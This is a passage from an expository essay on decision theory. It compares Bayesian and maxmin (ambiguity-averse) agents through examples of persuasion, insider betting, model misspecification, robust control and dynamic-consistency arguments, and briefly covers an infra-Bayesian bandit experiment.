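| Verdicts right if she always acquitted | 70% | 90% |

The judge would now be right far more often if she ignored the investigation, but by her own calculation she has no reason to. With a correct prior of 0.1, she would have put the chance of guilt at only 21 per cent after the same report and would have acquitted the defendant.

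A much smaller error would also hurt her. If the true share of guilty defendants is p, the judge gets a fraction 4/7 + 3p/7 of verdicts right by listening to the prosecutor, compared with 1 − p if she always acquits. Listening therefore lowers her accuracy by (3 − 10p)/7 whenever p is below 0.3. She has no margin for error because the prosecutor's reports bring her belief exactly to the point where she will convict. If guilt is more common than she thinks, she gains from listening. At p = 0.4, she is right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if she always acquitted.

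This judge's only mistake is her prior. She applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so her case doesn't fit Kamenica and Gentzkow's suggestion that limited rationality may be the cause if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world. Nor does faulty updating always make persuasion harmful. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) models someone who updates on news in a biased way, and proves that persuasion leaves that person no worse off than no persuasion. A sender who knows the exact bias can leave the person better or worse off than a sender who assumes there is none.

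### Betting against someone who knows more

A counterparty needs no inside knowledge to construct a Dutch book. A Bayesian agent can also lose to a counterparty that has inside knowledge, even if the agent's probabilities are right on average.

Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if a takeover goes through. Four in ten such takeovers go through. A counterparty with inside knowledge buys the ticket when the takeover will succeed, so the agent loses $60, and sells it when the takeover will fail, so the agent loses $40. The agent's average loss is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = $48 per ticket.

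The counterparty does not need to be certain. If the agent's price corresponds to a probability q, the true chance given what the counterparty knows is p, and the ticket pays S, then the counterparty's expected gain is

|p − q| · S

If the counterparty can sort takeovers into two equal groups, one with a 70 per cent chance of success and the other with a 10 per cent chance, the agent's 40 per cent estimate is still correct overall. But the counterparty can buy tickets on the first group and sell tickets on the second, gaining an average of $30 per ticket.

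In practice an agent can refuse to bet at exactly its own odds, but requiring a small margin gives it little protection. If someone offers $41 for a ticket the agent values at $40, the agent expects to make a dollar by selling. A risk-neutral agent would sell as many tickets as it could cover and lose $59 on each if the takeover succeeded. A risk-averse agent would sell fewer, but still some.

The agent's mistake is to use the success rate for takeovers in general instead of the rate for takeovers this counterparty wants to bet on. A Bayesian agent that suspects its counterparty could treat the offer itself as evidence, which is its main defence.

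Side bets can also be costly if the agent's odds are wrong. In the version of Myerson's auction with weak correlation, a low-value bidder thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the other bidder's value is high, and expects to break even on the side bet. If the chance is actually 55 per cent, the bidder loses about $66 on average, over six times what the object is worth to it. A seller that knew the true chance could design the bet to profit from the bidder's error.

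### Growing confident in the wrong model

A Bayesian agent with a bad prior will usually learn from its losses if the prior gives some weight to the process that actually produces the data. If the prior gives that process no weight, the agent has a misspecified model, and more evidence may not help.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the agent's beliefs in this case. Under certain conditions, as the data accumulate, the agent's probability concentrates on a particular set of the models it considers. These are the models that predict the data least badly. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p* and a model p_θ is

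D(p*, p_θ) = Σₓ p*(x) · log [p*(x) / p_θ(x)]

A model's divergence from the truth is zero if the model is exactly right, and grows as the model gives lower probabilities to things that often happen. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much more flexible families of models. The agent's beliefs concentrate near the models with the smallest divergence.

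Suppose a firm's agent buys parts that fail 20 per cent of the time, but it considers only two possible failure rates, 10 per cent and 30 per cent. The agent will come to believe the 30 per cent model because it has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rate (0.026, against 0.044 for the 10 per cent model). If the agent starts at even odds and sees 100 failures among 500 parts, it will favour 30 per cent by more than 11,000 to 1. The supplier can then sell it a warranty that pays $100 for each failed part, for $29 per part. The agent thinks the warranty is worth $30 per part, but it costs the supplier only $20 on average. The agent becomes more certain that the warranty is a bargain as more shipments arrive.

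Berk's limiting set can contain more than one model, and he gave an example in which the agent's beliefs never settle down. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent thinks that a fair coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time. These models are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. A lead of five heads puts the odds at 243 to 1 in favour of the second model. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent keeps moving from near certainty in one model to near certainty in the other. A counterparty that knows the coin is fair could sell the agent overpriced bets on whichever side it currently favours. A later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gave conditions under which beliefs do converge on a single model, even if that model is wrong.

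The agent could protect itself against the warranty by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent. But this still assumes that the rate stays the same, and a supplier can choose when to change it. Suppose the agent starts by treating all rates as equally likely and receives 500 good parts. It now gives the next part a 99.8 per cent (501/502) chance of working. If the supplier then ships only faulty parts, the agent still gives the next part an 83 per cent chance of working after 100 failures in a row.

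Kleijn and van der Vaart's result assumes a random sample from one distribution, so it does not cover this supplier. The outcome is even harder to predict if the data depend on the agent's actions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that the agents' actions sometimes never converge.

### What a correct prior guarantees

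A defender of the Bayesian agent can reply that these losses all come from wrong beliefs, including wrong beliefs about which bets a counterparty will offer. If the agent's prior is correct, it chooses the available act with the highest true expected utility. Walking away is an available act, so the agent never does worse in expectation than by walking away. No other rule, including maxmin, can do better on average with the same options and information. The judge with the right prior is as accurate as if the prosecutor had never investigated, and Myerson's bidders break even.

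This guarantee is strong, but the agent cannot tell from its own beliefs whether it applies. A judge who wrongly believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty expects to be right 70 per cent of the time, just as a judge who correctly believes it does. The guarantee also does not limit the agent's losses if its prior is wrong, and a counterparty may look for deals on which the agent's errors lose it the most.

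Breaking even is a low standard when there was a lot to gain, even for an agent with a correct prior. Myerson's bidders would have shared $30 in a second-price auction. A firm could reasonably object if its agent kept breaking even while its suppliers took the entire surplus.

The guarantee also takes the available options as given, but the counterparty chose them after considering how the agent would respond. Suppose the judge could bind herself to convict only if guilt was at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best investigation would then point to guilt for one in 21 innocent defendants, and the judge would be right in about 97 per cent of cases instead of 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained could force the prosecutor to reveal everything. But the prosecutor has to believe the threat. A judge who maximises expected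 utility in each case would convict a defendant who was 80 per cent likely to be guilty, and a prosecutor who knows this has no reason to provide better evidence. A judge with a set of priors may demand stronger evidence without binding herself.

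## The case for maxmin caution

A maxmin agent whose set of priors contains the true distribution gets much the same guarantee as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. This condition is weaker because the maxmin agent does not need to know which of its priors is correct.

### A floor under the expected payoff

Let P be the agent's set of priors, f the act it chooses and p* the true distribution. The agent values f at its lowest expected utility over P, so if p* is in P,

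Σₛ p*(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) = V(f)

Suppose the agent can also walk away, which is worth 0 whatever happens. It then takes f only if V(f) is at least 0, so its true expected payoff is at least 0. No other rule guarantees a higher minimum expected payoff over P, because the maxmin agent picks the act with the highest minimum.

The proof doesn't depend on how p* is chosen. The floor holds even if a counterparty chooses p* after seeing which act the agent took, as long as p* is in P. It also holds if p* is outside P but is a weighted average of priors in P. An act's expected utility under that average is the weighted average of its expected utilities under those priors, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

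Maxmin caution protects the buyer of spare parts whose two models put the failure rate at 10 and 30 per cent when the true rate was 20. The Bayesian buyer paid $29 for a warranty worth $20. A maxmin buyer that keeps both rates in its set values the warranty at $10 and refuses it. Seeing more shipments doesn't change that valuation, for the same reason that Halpern and Leung's robot never learned about its cupcakes, but here the failure to learn saves the buyer $9 a part.

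### The gap between buying and selling prices

Suppose a ticket pays S if some event happens, and a maxmin agent's probabilities for the event range from l to h. The agent has one price for buying the ticket and another for selling it.

- Buying at price x is worth pS − x under a prior p. This is lowest when p = l, so the agent buys only if x is at most lS.
- Selling at price y is worth y − pS. This is lowest when p = h, so the agent sells only if y is at least hS.

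At any price between lS and hS the agent does nothing. Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability starts from such pairs of prices. Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* shows that an ambiguity-averse investor choosing between a safe and an uncertain asset also has a range of prices at which it neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short. An expected-utility investor has exactly one such price.

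The gap protects the agent against people who know more. In the takeover example, an insider could tell which $100 tickets had a 70 per cent chance of paying and which had a 10 per cent chance, and a Bayesian agent trading at $40 lost $30 per ticket. A maxmin agent whose probabilities run from 10 to 70 per cent buys at $10 or less and sells at $70 or more. The insider would have to pay at least $70 for a ticket worth $70, or accept at most $10 for one worth $10, so there is no profit in either trade. If p is the true chance given what the insider knows, the insider's best expected gain per ticket is

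S · max(0, p − h, l − p)

which is zero whenever p lies between l and h. An insider who knew the outcome for certain would have a p of 0 or 1. The agent would then be safe only with a range from 0 to 1, and it would never pay anything for a ticket.

However, a refusal to trade does not prove that an agent has a set of priors. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) study traders who can place limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at a stated price or better. They prove that whatever an ambiguity-averse trader does in such a market, some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would do the same. A Bayesian with the right beliefs could therefore get the same protection.

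### A judge who is unsure how many defendants are guilty

The judge facing a strategic prosecutor is a harder test, because acquitting is not safe in the way that refusing to trade is. Suppose her prior probabilities of guilt now range from 0.1 to 0.3. The prosecutor's investigation flags every guilty defendant and a fraction x of the innocent ones, where x is the false-alarm rate. The judge must convict or acquit and cannot randomize between the two.

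If she updates prior by prior when a defendant is flagged, a prior of p becomes p / (p + (1 − p)x). Convicting looks worst under the prior of 0.1 and acquitting looks worst under the prior of 0.3. She convicts if

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9x) ≥ 0.7x / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This simplifies to x² ≤ 1/21, so she accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 0.22. The Bayesian judge with a prior of 0.3 accepts up to 3/7, or 0.43.

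Suppose instead that the judge commits to a plan before the investigation. If she convicts everyone flagged, the fraction of cases she gets right is 1 − (1 − p)x, which is at worst 1 − 0.9x, when p = 0.1. If she acquits everyone, the fraction is 1 − p, which is at worst 0.7. She therefore follows the reports if 1 − 0.9x is at least 0.7, that is, if the false-alarm rate x is at most 1/3.

The prosecutor will choose the highest false-alarm rate that the judge accepts, with these results:

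| Judge | Highest false-alarm rate accepted | Verdicts right if 10% are guilty | Verdicts right if 30% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 0.3 | 0.43 | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| Maxmin, plans in advance | 0.33 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Bayesian, prior 0.2 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Maxmin, updates after the report | 0.22 | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Bayesian, prior 0.1 | 0.11 | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Acquits everyone | none | 90.0% | 70.0% |

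The judge who plans in advance is guaranteed to be right at least 70 per cent of the time, whatever the true share of guilty defendants within her range. But acquitting everyone would guarantee the same 70 per cent, and if 10 per cent of defendants are guilty, it would make her right 90 per cent of the time.

The judge who updates after the report does better, even though she is dynamically inconsistent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, she would plan to convict flagged defendants and then refuse to. The plan looks good beforehand partly because the investigation clears most of the innocent, but once a defendant has been flagged, she considers only flagged defendants. The prosecutor can foresee her refusal and has to investigate more carefully. Her inconsistency partly substitutes for a commitment to demand better evidence.

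A single prior can produce the same behavior, though. The updating judge's cutoff is the geometric mean of 1/9 and 3/7, the cutoffs for Bayesian judges with priors of 0.1 and 0.3, so she behaves exactly like a Bayesian judge with a prior of 0.18. Against this prosecutor, a Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 is right even more often, but her low prior makes her less accurate when the quality of the evidence is fixed. If 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and every investigation has a false-alarm rate of 0.2, that Bayesian acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time, while following the reports would make her right 86 per cent of the time.

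*Persuasion under ambiguity* (Hedlund, Kauffeldt and Lammert) studies a general version of this problem and finds that people with a range of priors tend to be harder to persuade. More pessimism makes persuasion harder if the payoff of the action the sender wants varies more with the truth than the payoff of the alternative, and easier if it varies less. For example, a pessimistic customer might be easily persuaded to buy insurance. The payoffs of the judge's two verdicts vary equally with the truth, so only her range of priors matters, not her degree of pessimism.

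Planning in advance also helps the receiver when the sender can make its messages ambiguous. Cheng (2020) proves that if both sides use the maxmin rule and the receiver chooses its response to every message beforehand, the sender never gains from ambiguous information. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (2025) extends the result to cases where both sides start with the same set of priors, as long as there are only two states and two actions.

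### How wide the set should be

In all these examples, someone has already chosen a set that contains the truth. Suppose the agent posts prices for takeover tickets at the two ends of its range. Some of its customers are insiders, and others are hedgers, such as a firm that would lose business if a takeover went ahead. The hedgers have no inside information and will pay up to $55 for a ticket worth $40 on average.

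| Range of probabilities | Buys at | Sells at | Loss per ticket to insiders | Gain per ticket from hedgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% only | $40 | $40 | $30 | $0 |
| 30% to 50% | $30 | $50 | $20 | $10 |
| 20% to 60% | $20 | $60 | $10 | no sale |
| 10% to 70% | $10 | $70 | $0 | no sale |

With the range from 30 to 50 per cent, the agent still loses $20 per ticket to insiders, because the range contains the success rate for takeovers in general but not the rates for the takeovers that insiders pick. Only the widest range covers those, and it drives away every hedger. The agent earns more with the narrower range if fewer than a third of its customers are insiders, and more with the widest range if more than a third are. So whoever chooses the range needs a rough estimate of the share of customers who are insiders, which is the kind of probability that a maxmin agent is supposed to do without.

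Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the agent allows for too many ways a model could be wrong, the theory may offer little useful guidance on what to do. A maxmin agent that rules nothing out will refuse any purchase that could lose money.

### Experiments with a cautious learning agent

The same trade-off appears in a test of infra-Bayesianism, a framework that AI safety researchers developed for agents that cannot model the whole world they act in. An infra-Bayesian agent holds sets of probability distributions, chooses by worst-case expected value, and updates in a way designed to keep its plans consistent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents.

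In the main experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One gives 1 point 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that gives points more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives points more often, but not to whether the world is risky, and it assumes the worst about that. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against an agent that knew everything about its world.

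| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (99%) | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent was far safer than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no different from one with a correct prior. The Bayesian with the wrong prior learned about the trap too late, because the trap looks like a good arm until it goes off. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its current beliefs, barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent.

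The Bayesian agent's prior had to be very wrong to lead it into the trap. The regret figures fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm in a risky world, which lowers that arm's average payoff by 10 points. An agent that assigns probability r to the world being risky therefore expects 0.7 − 10r per pull from the trapped arm, which pays more often, and 0.3 from the other. It avoids the trapped arm if r is above 4 per cent, so a Bayesian that began with even odds on a risky world would also have been cautious.

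In mostly safe worlds, caution lost the infra-Bayesian agent many points. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled that arm 99 times in what was apparently a run of 100. The Bayesian agent's median regret doesn't reflect its rare disasters, but losing 1,000 points in 1.5 per cent of runs averages only 15 points per run, well below the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret.

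A second experiment used two arms whose chances of paying could change at every step, perhaps in response to the agent. The agent knew only that the first arm's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm because its lowest possible chance was higher. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that some priors are bad, which most Bayesians already accept.

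The tests were also very small, with two arms, a few hypotheses and, judging by the figures, about 200 runs for each condition of the main experiment. The trap was set before play began, so no agent in that experiment faced a counterparty that adapted to its behavior.

### When no model in the set is right

Maxmin caution covers uncertainty about which prior in the set is correct, but not the possibility that none of them is. Formenti (2026) calls the first ambiguity and the second misspecification in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. If the truth is neither in the set nor an average of its priors, the maxmin guarantee does not limit how much the agent could lose.

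Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a method for this problem into economics from robust control, a branch of engineering. The agent starts with one model q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p, but who pays a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

V(f) = min over all p of [Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + λ · D(p, q)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a higher λ means more trust in the model. The Bayesian agent valued buying the $55 item at $5, and the maxmin agent valued it at −$15. A robust agent with the Bayesian agent's model falls in between. With λ = 100, it values the purchase at $1.30 and buys. With λ = 50, it values the purchase at −$1.74 and refuses, because it gives weight to the possibility that the chance of a $100 item is only 13 per cent instead of 1/3.

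Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the method to a set of models Q, with a penalty that depends on the distance from p to the nearest model in the set. They describe the other distributions as a protective belt around Q. If λ is infinite there is no belt, and the rule becomes ordinary maxmin. Otherwise the definition of V gives a guarantee that holds for any true distribution:

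Σₛ p*(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ V(f) − λ · min over q in Q of D(p*, q)

The guarantee weakens gradually as the truth moves away from the models. Suppose the agent uses the single model above with λ = 100, and the true chance of a $100 item is 20 per cent. Its expected loss is then $3, just within the formula's limit of $3.07. Someone still has to choose λ, just as someone has to choose the width of a maxmin agent's set.

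*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani 2025) models an agent that adjusts its caution in response to data. One example shows why neither fixed trust nor fixed distrust of the agent's models works well. An agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1 each time, or stay out. It thinks the coin lands heads either 90 or 40 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 60 per cent. The 40 per cent model fits better, so a Bayesian agent ends up always betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. A maxmin agent with both models stays out. But it would also stay out if the coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, giving up an average of 0.8 per toss forever.

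Lanzani's agent becomes more cautious when its best model explains the past much worse than an unrestricted alternative would, and less cautious when the model fits. If one model fits best whatever the agent does, and a technical continuity condition holds, this way of adjusting caution can bring the agent's long-run average payoff close to the most it could have guaranteed against every outcome, and close to the best possible payoff if one of its models is correct. Rules that always react more strongly or more weakly to a poor fit don't achieve both results in some problems.

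The result assumes that each action always has the same chances of producing each outcome. A supplier that ships good parts until the agent relaxes and then switches to bad ones breaks this assumption. Formenti applies the theory to games in which players see only part of what their opponents do, and finds that greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on which outcomes are stable.

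### Whether cautious traders keep their wealth

An agent that never makes a bad trade can still fall behind others that make more good ones. Economists study this with market models in which different kinds of trader invest over a long period. A trader "survives" if its consumption does not shrink towards zero.

In Condie's *Living with ambiguity* (2008), maxmin investors trade with expected-utility maximisers who have correct beliefs. The maxmin investors eventually vanish, even if their set of priors contains the true distribution, unless they are fully insured, meaning that they consume the same amount in every state. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2012) explains why. A maxmin investor behaves as if it believed whichever prior is worst for its own holdings, and that belief is wrong unless the investor is fully insured. Everyone can be fully insured only if the economy's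 total output is certain. According to Beker's *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, survival also requires the true distribution to lie in the interior of the set of priors.

This does not contradict the maxmin guarantee, which compares the agent with one that declines to trade, not with traders who know the true odds. Guerdjikova and Sciubba also object that Condie's comparison doesn't separate the effect of ambiguity aversion from that of information, since the maxmin investors are both more averse to ambiguity and less well informed. They instead give everyone the same correct information and use the smooth model, the milder form of ambiguity aversion.

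The published version, *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015), finds that the survival of ambiguity-averse investors depends on how their aversion changes with wealth. If the ambiguity persists and total output is uncertain, investors whose aversion stays the same or rises as they get richer do not survive. Investors whose aversion falls with wealth can survive, and can even drive out expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs, if their prudence towards ambiguity, which leads them to save, is more than twice their aversion to it. According to the working paper, these investors still lose wealth by choosing as if they had wrong beliefs, but they save more than the others, which can more than make up for the loss. Their survival therefore does not show that caution gets an investor better deals.

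Other models differ on which investors prevail. In Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2017), *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?*, investors form expectations from past observations, and if they have long memories and perceive only a little ambiguity, only the pessimists survive. In *Endogenous Aggregate Beliefs* (2024), wealth shifts until only the least ambiguity-averse investors affect prices. Condie's results and those of Guerdjikova and Sciubba also provide little evidence about how a maxmin trader would fare against Bayesians whose priors are wrong, because the expected-utility maximisers in their main comparisons have correct beliefs.

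## How a bookmaker can exploit an ambiguity-averse agent

The maxmin guarantee covers only a single choice. If the agent makes a plan, receives new information and then chooses again, prior-by-prior updating can make the agent prefer to abandon the plan. A bookmaker can charge the agent once to adopt the plan and again to abandon it, even if the bookmaker knows no more about the bets than the agent does.

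### A fee for a plan that the agent drops

Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Black has the known odds here, as red did in Ellsberg's urn. The agent uses the maxmin rule, its priors include every possible mix of red and yellow, and its utility equals the amount of money it receives.

The bookmaker offers two deals. The first is a free ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow. The second costs a small fee, say $1, and the bookmaker tells the agent after the draw whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $10. If it isn't, the agent can bet on either black or red and gets $10 if the bet is right.

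| When | Option | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Take the free ticket | $3.33 |
| Before the draw | Pay $1 and plan to bet on red | $5.67 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | Bet on red as planned | −$1.00 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | Bet on black instead | $2.33 |

Paying the fee and planning to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The free ticket might have only a 1/3 chance, since there may be no yellow balls, so the agent pays. Once it hears that the ball is not yellow, it switches to black, which has at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while red might have no chance. The agent has in effect bet on "black or yellow", which the free ticket already offered, so it is $1 worse off whichever ball is drawn.

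The bookmaker can take more if the agent already owns the "black or yellow" ticket. By the same calculations, the agent would pay up to $3.33 to swap it for a "red or yellow" ticket. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, it would pay up to another $3.33 to swap red for black. If the bookmaker charges $3 for each swap, the agent ends up with the ticket it started with, minus the fees:

| Ball | Agent keeps its ticket | Agent makes the swaps |
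|---|---|---|
| Black | $10 | $4 |
| Red | $0 | −$6 |
| Yellow | $10 | $7 |

A Bayesian agent would never pay both fees. It pays for the first swap only if it thinks red is more likely than black, and hearing that the ball is not yellow gives it no reason to change its mind.

These fees are large because the set of priors is as wide as possible. If the agent knew that at least 20 balls were red and at least 20 were yellow, it would pay at most $1.67 for the first swap and $0.67 for the second. The fees shrink as the range narrows around equal numbers of red and yellow, but they reach zero only when the agent has a single prior.

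### Paying not to know

The agent in these examples is naive, meaning it expects to carry out its plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices. It knows it would end up betting on black, so it sees the $1 deal as the free ticket minus $1 and rejects the deal.

But an agent that foresees how news will change its choice may pay to avoid hearing it. Suppose the agent can bet on "red or yellow" immediately, or wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and then choose its bet, with the same payoffs. Betting immediately is worth $6.67. Waiting is worth only $3.33, because the agent knows it would switch to black. A bookmaker who was about to announce whether the ball is yellow could therefore charge the agent up to $3.33 to keep quiet. A Bayesian agent would pay nothing, since it can always ignore news that doesn't help.

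Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that an ambiguity-averse agent refuses information because it has no other way to stick to its plan, not because it dislikes information. If it could bind itself to a plan, information would never make it worse off.

To separate the value of information from the value of commitment, Siniscalchi changes the example so that the news is useful. An agent that hears nothing can bet only on red or on "black or yellow", and the better of these is worth $3.33. An agent that hears the news can collect $10 if the ball is yellow and otherwise choose between red and black. If it could commit in advance to red, this would be worth $6.67, so the news would be worth $3.33. Without commitment, it will switch to black and get the equivalent of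 "black or yellow", which is worth only $3.33, so its inability to commit cancels the whole value of the news.

Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theory of choice might offer: room for every attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (the agent carries out its plans), and consequentialism (the agent chooses only on the basis of what can still happen). No theory can offer all three in full, because Ellsberg's pattern violates the sure-thing principle, the condition that gives a Bayesian agent both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown only that they would rather give up ambiguity aversion than dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

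Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagree with Siniscalchi about whether the agent should change its mind. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because nobody can reason away a craving, but they argue that a set of priors is a model the agent built and could revise. Siniscalchi answers that a theorist should let the agent reconsider and then accept whatever preferences it still has. He agrees, however, that naive choice is irrational, because it can leave the agent worse off in every state.

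In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend the change of preference itself. The plan to bet on red has a known chance of winning before the draw but an unknown chance after the news, so an agent that likes known odds loses its reason for preferring red. They reject the assumption that a plan must be worth as much as a one-off bet with the same payoffs. A sophisticated agent that knew the news was coming would take into account, when valuing the plan, that its odds would become unknown.

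These are good answers to the charge of irrationality, but they do less to protect the agent from exploitation. A bookmaker can collect a fee for silence whether or not the agent is irrational to pay it. Planning ahead also helps only if the agent knows what is coming. If it swaps its ticket without expecting an announcement and a second offer, it will pay both fees. A Bayesian agent is safe from this sequence even if it foresees none of the offers.

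### Refusing a certain $5

Foresight works better against the two bets on rain that Elga describes. An agent whose probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 per cent refuses each bet on its own, although the two together pay $5 for certain. Elga considers several ways in which an agent with imprecise probabilities could avoid refusing both, and rejects them all:

- The agent could narrow its beliefs to match its choices. Refusing bet A would raise its probability of rain to between 60 and 80 per cent, and it would then accept bet B. But by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make it confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket should make it confident of dry weather. Its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
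- It could plan to accept B whenever it refuses A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, accepting it has the same consequences whether or not she has already refused A, so it's hard to see why an old plan should matter to her.
- It could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45 per cent. But then it would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision that a range was supposed to avoid.

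The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise probabilities, accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. He thought that requiring it to accept one would make its judgments too rigid. Chandler points out that a single probability distribution represents agnosticism badly, which is a reason to want an alternative despite the difficulties.

Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against a maxmin agent that knows it will be offered both bets. The agent can predict that it will take B if it takes A and refuse B otherwise. Taking A therefore guarantees $5 and refusing it yields nothing, so the agent takes both. Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with noticing this, and adds that the same rule can require an agent to pay to avoid information.

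The argument is therefore weaker against maxmin than against theories such as Levi's, which allow an agent either to take a bet or to refuse it.

### Sticking to the plan

An agent that always carried out its plans would not need to pay to avoid information. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff proposed rules for updating on new information that make an agent carry out its plans, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an example about sunk costs to criticise these rules.

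In this version, the agent can pay $3 before the draw to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If it doesn't pay, it gets nothing for yellow. Either way, if the ball is not yellow, it then bets on red or black for $10.

| Plan | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Pay $3, then bet on red | $3.67 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | $3.33 |
| Pay $3, then bet on black | $0.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | $0.00 |

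The agent pays, planning to bet on red. If it updated prior by prior, it would switch to black after learning that the ball was not yellow. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's method, the agent first discards every prior with fewer than 20 red balls. The chance of red then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, as does the chance of black. Both bets are now worth the same in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to abandon red.

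If the price had been $4, the agent would not have paid, and would have bet on black. So its bet depends on money it has already spent, even though the news and the choice are the same in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein remark that economics teachers work hard to teach students to ignore sunk costs.

Siniscalchi doesn't find this example compelling, because the sunk cost matters only through its effect on which plan was best. He is more troubled that the same news can leave the agent facing different amounts of ambiguity. Suppose an urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent hears that the ball drawn is not yellow and has to bet on red or black. Under one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, if yellow would have paid the same prize as a winning bet, the agent keeps only the prior with 30 balls of each colour and gives red a probability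 of 1/2. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent keeps all its priors, and its probability for red ranges from 0 to 1/2. Siniscalchi thinks that ambiguity should depend on what the agent knows, so he considers this a serious drawback of requiring dynamic consistency.

In the ticket example, however, the rule works. The agent pays for "red or yellow" because it wants the known odds, then refuses to pay for a swap back to black.

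### Remembering what might have happened

Infra-Bayesian agents also stick to their plans, but they do it without discarding priors. When news rules out some states, the agent records for each prior how much those states would have contributed to its expected utility. Let E be the set of states that are still possible, and let g be the act that determines what the agent would have received in the others. After the news, the agent values an act f at

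V(f | E) = min over p in P of [Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) for s in E + Σ p(s) · u(g(s)) for s not in E]

The full update also rescales these values, which doesn't affect their order.

In the ticket example, suppose a prior gives red a probability of r. Yellow then has a probability of 2/3 − r and would have paid $10, so the agent carries forward 10(2/3 − r) for that prior. After it hears that the ball is not yellow, its two options are worth:

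- Red: 10r + 10(2/3 − r) = $6.67 under every prior.
- Black: 10/3 + 10(2/3 − r), which is lowest at $3.33, when r is 2/3.

The agent stays with red. It is repeating the calculation it made before the draw, so it cannot reach a different answer.

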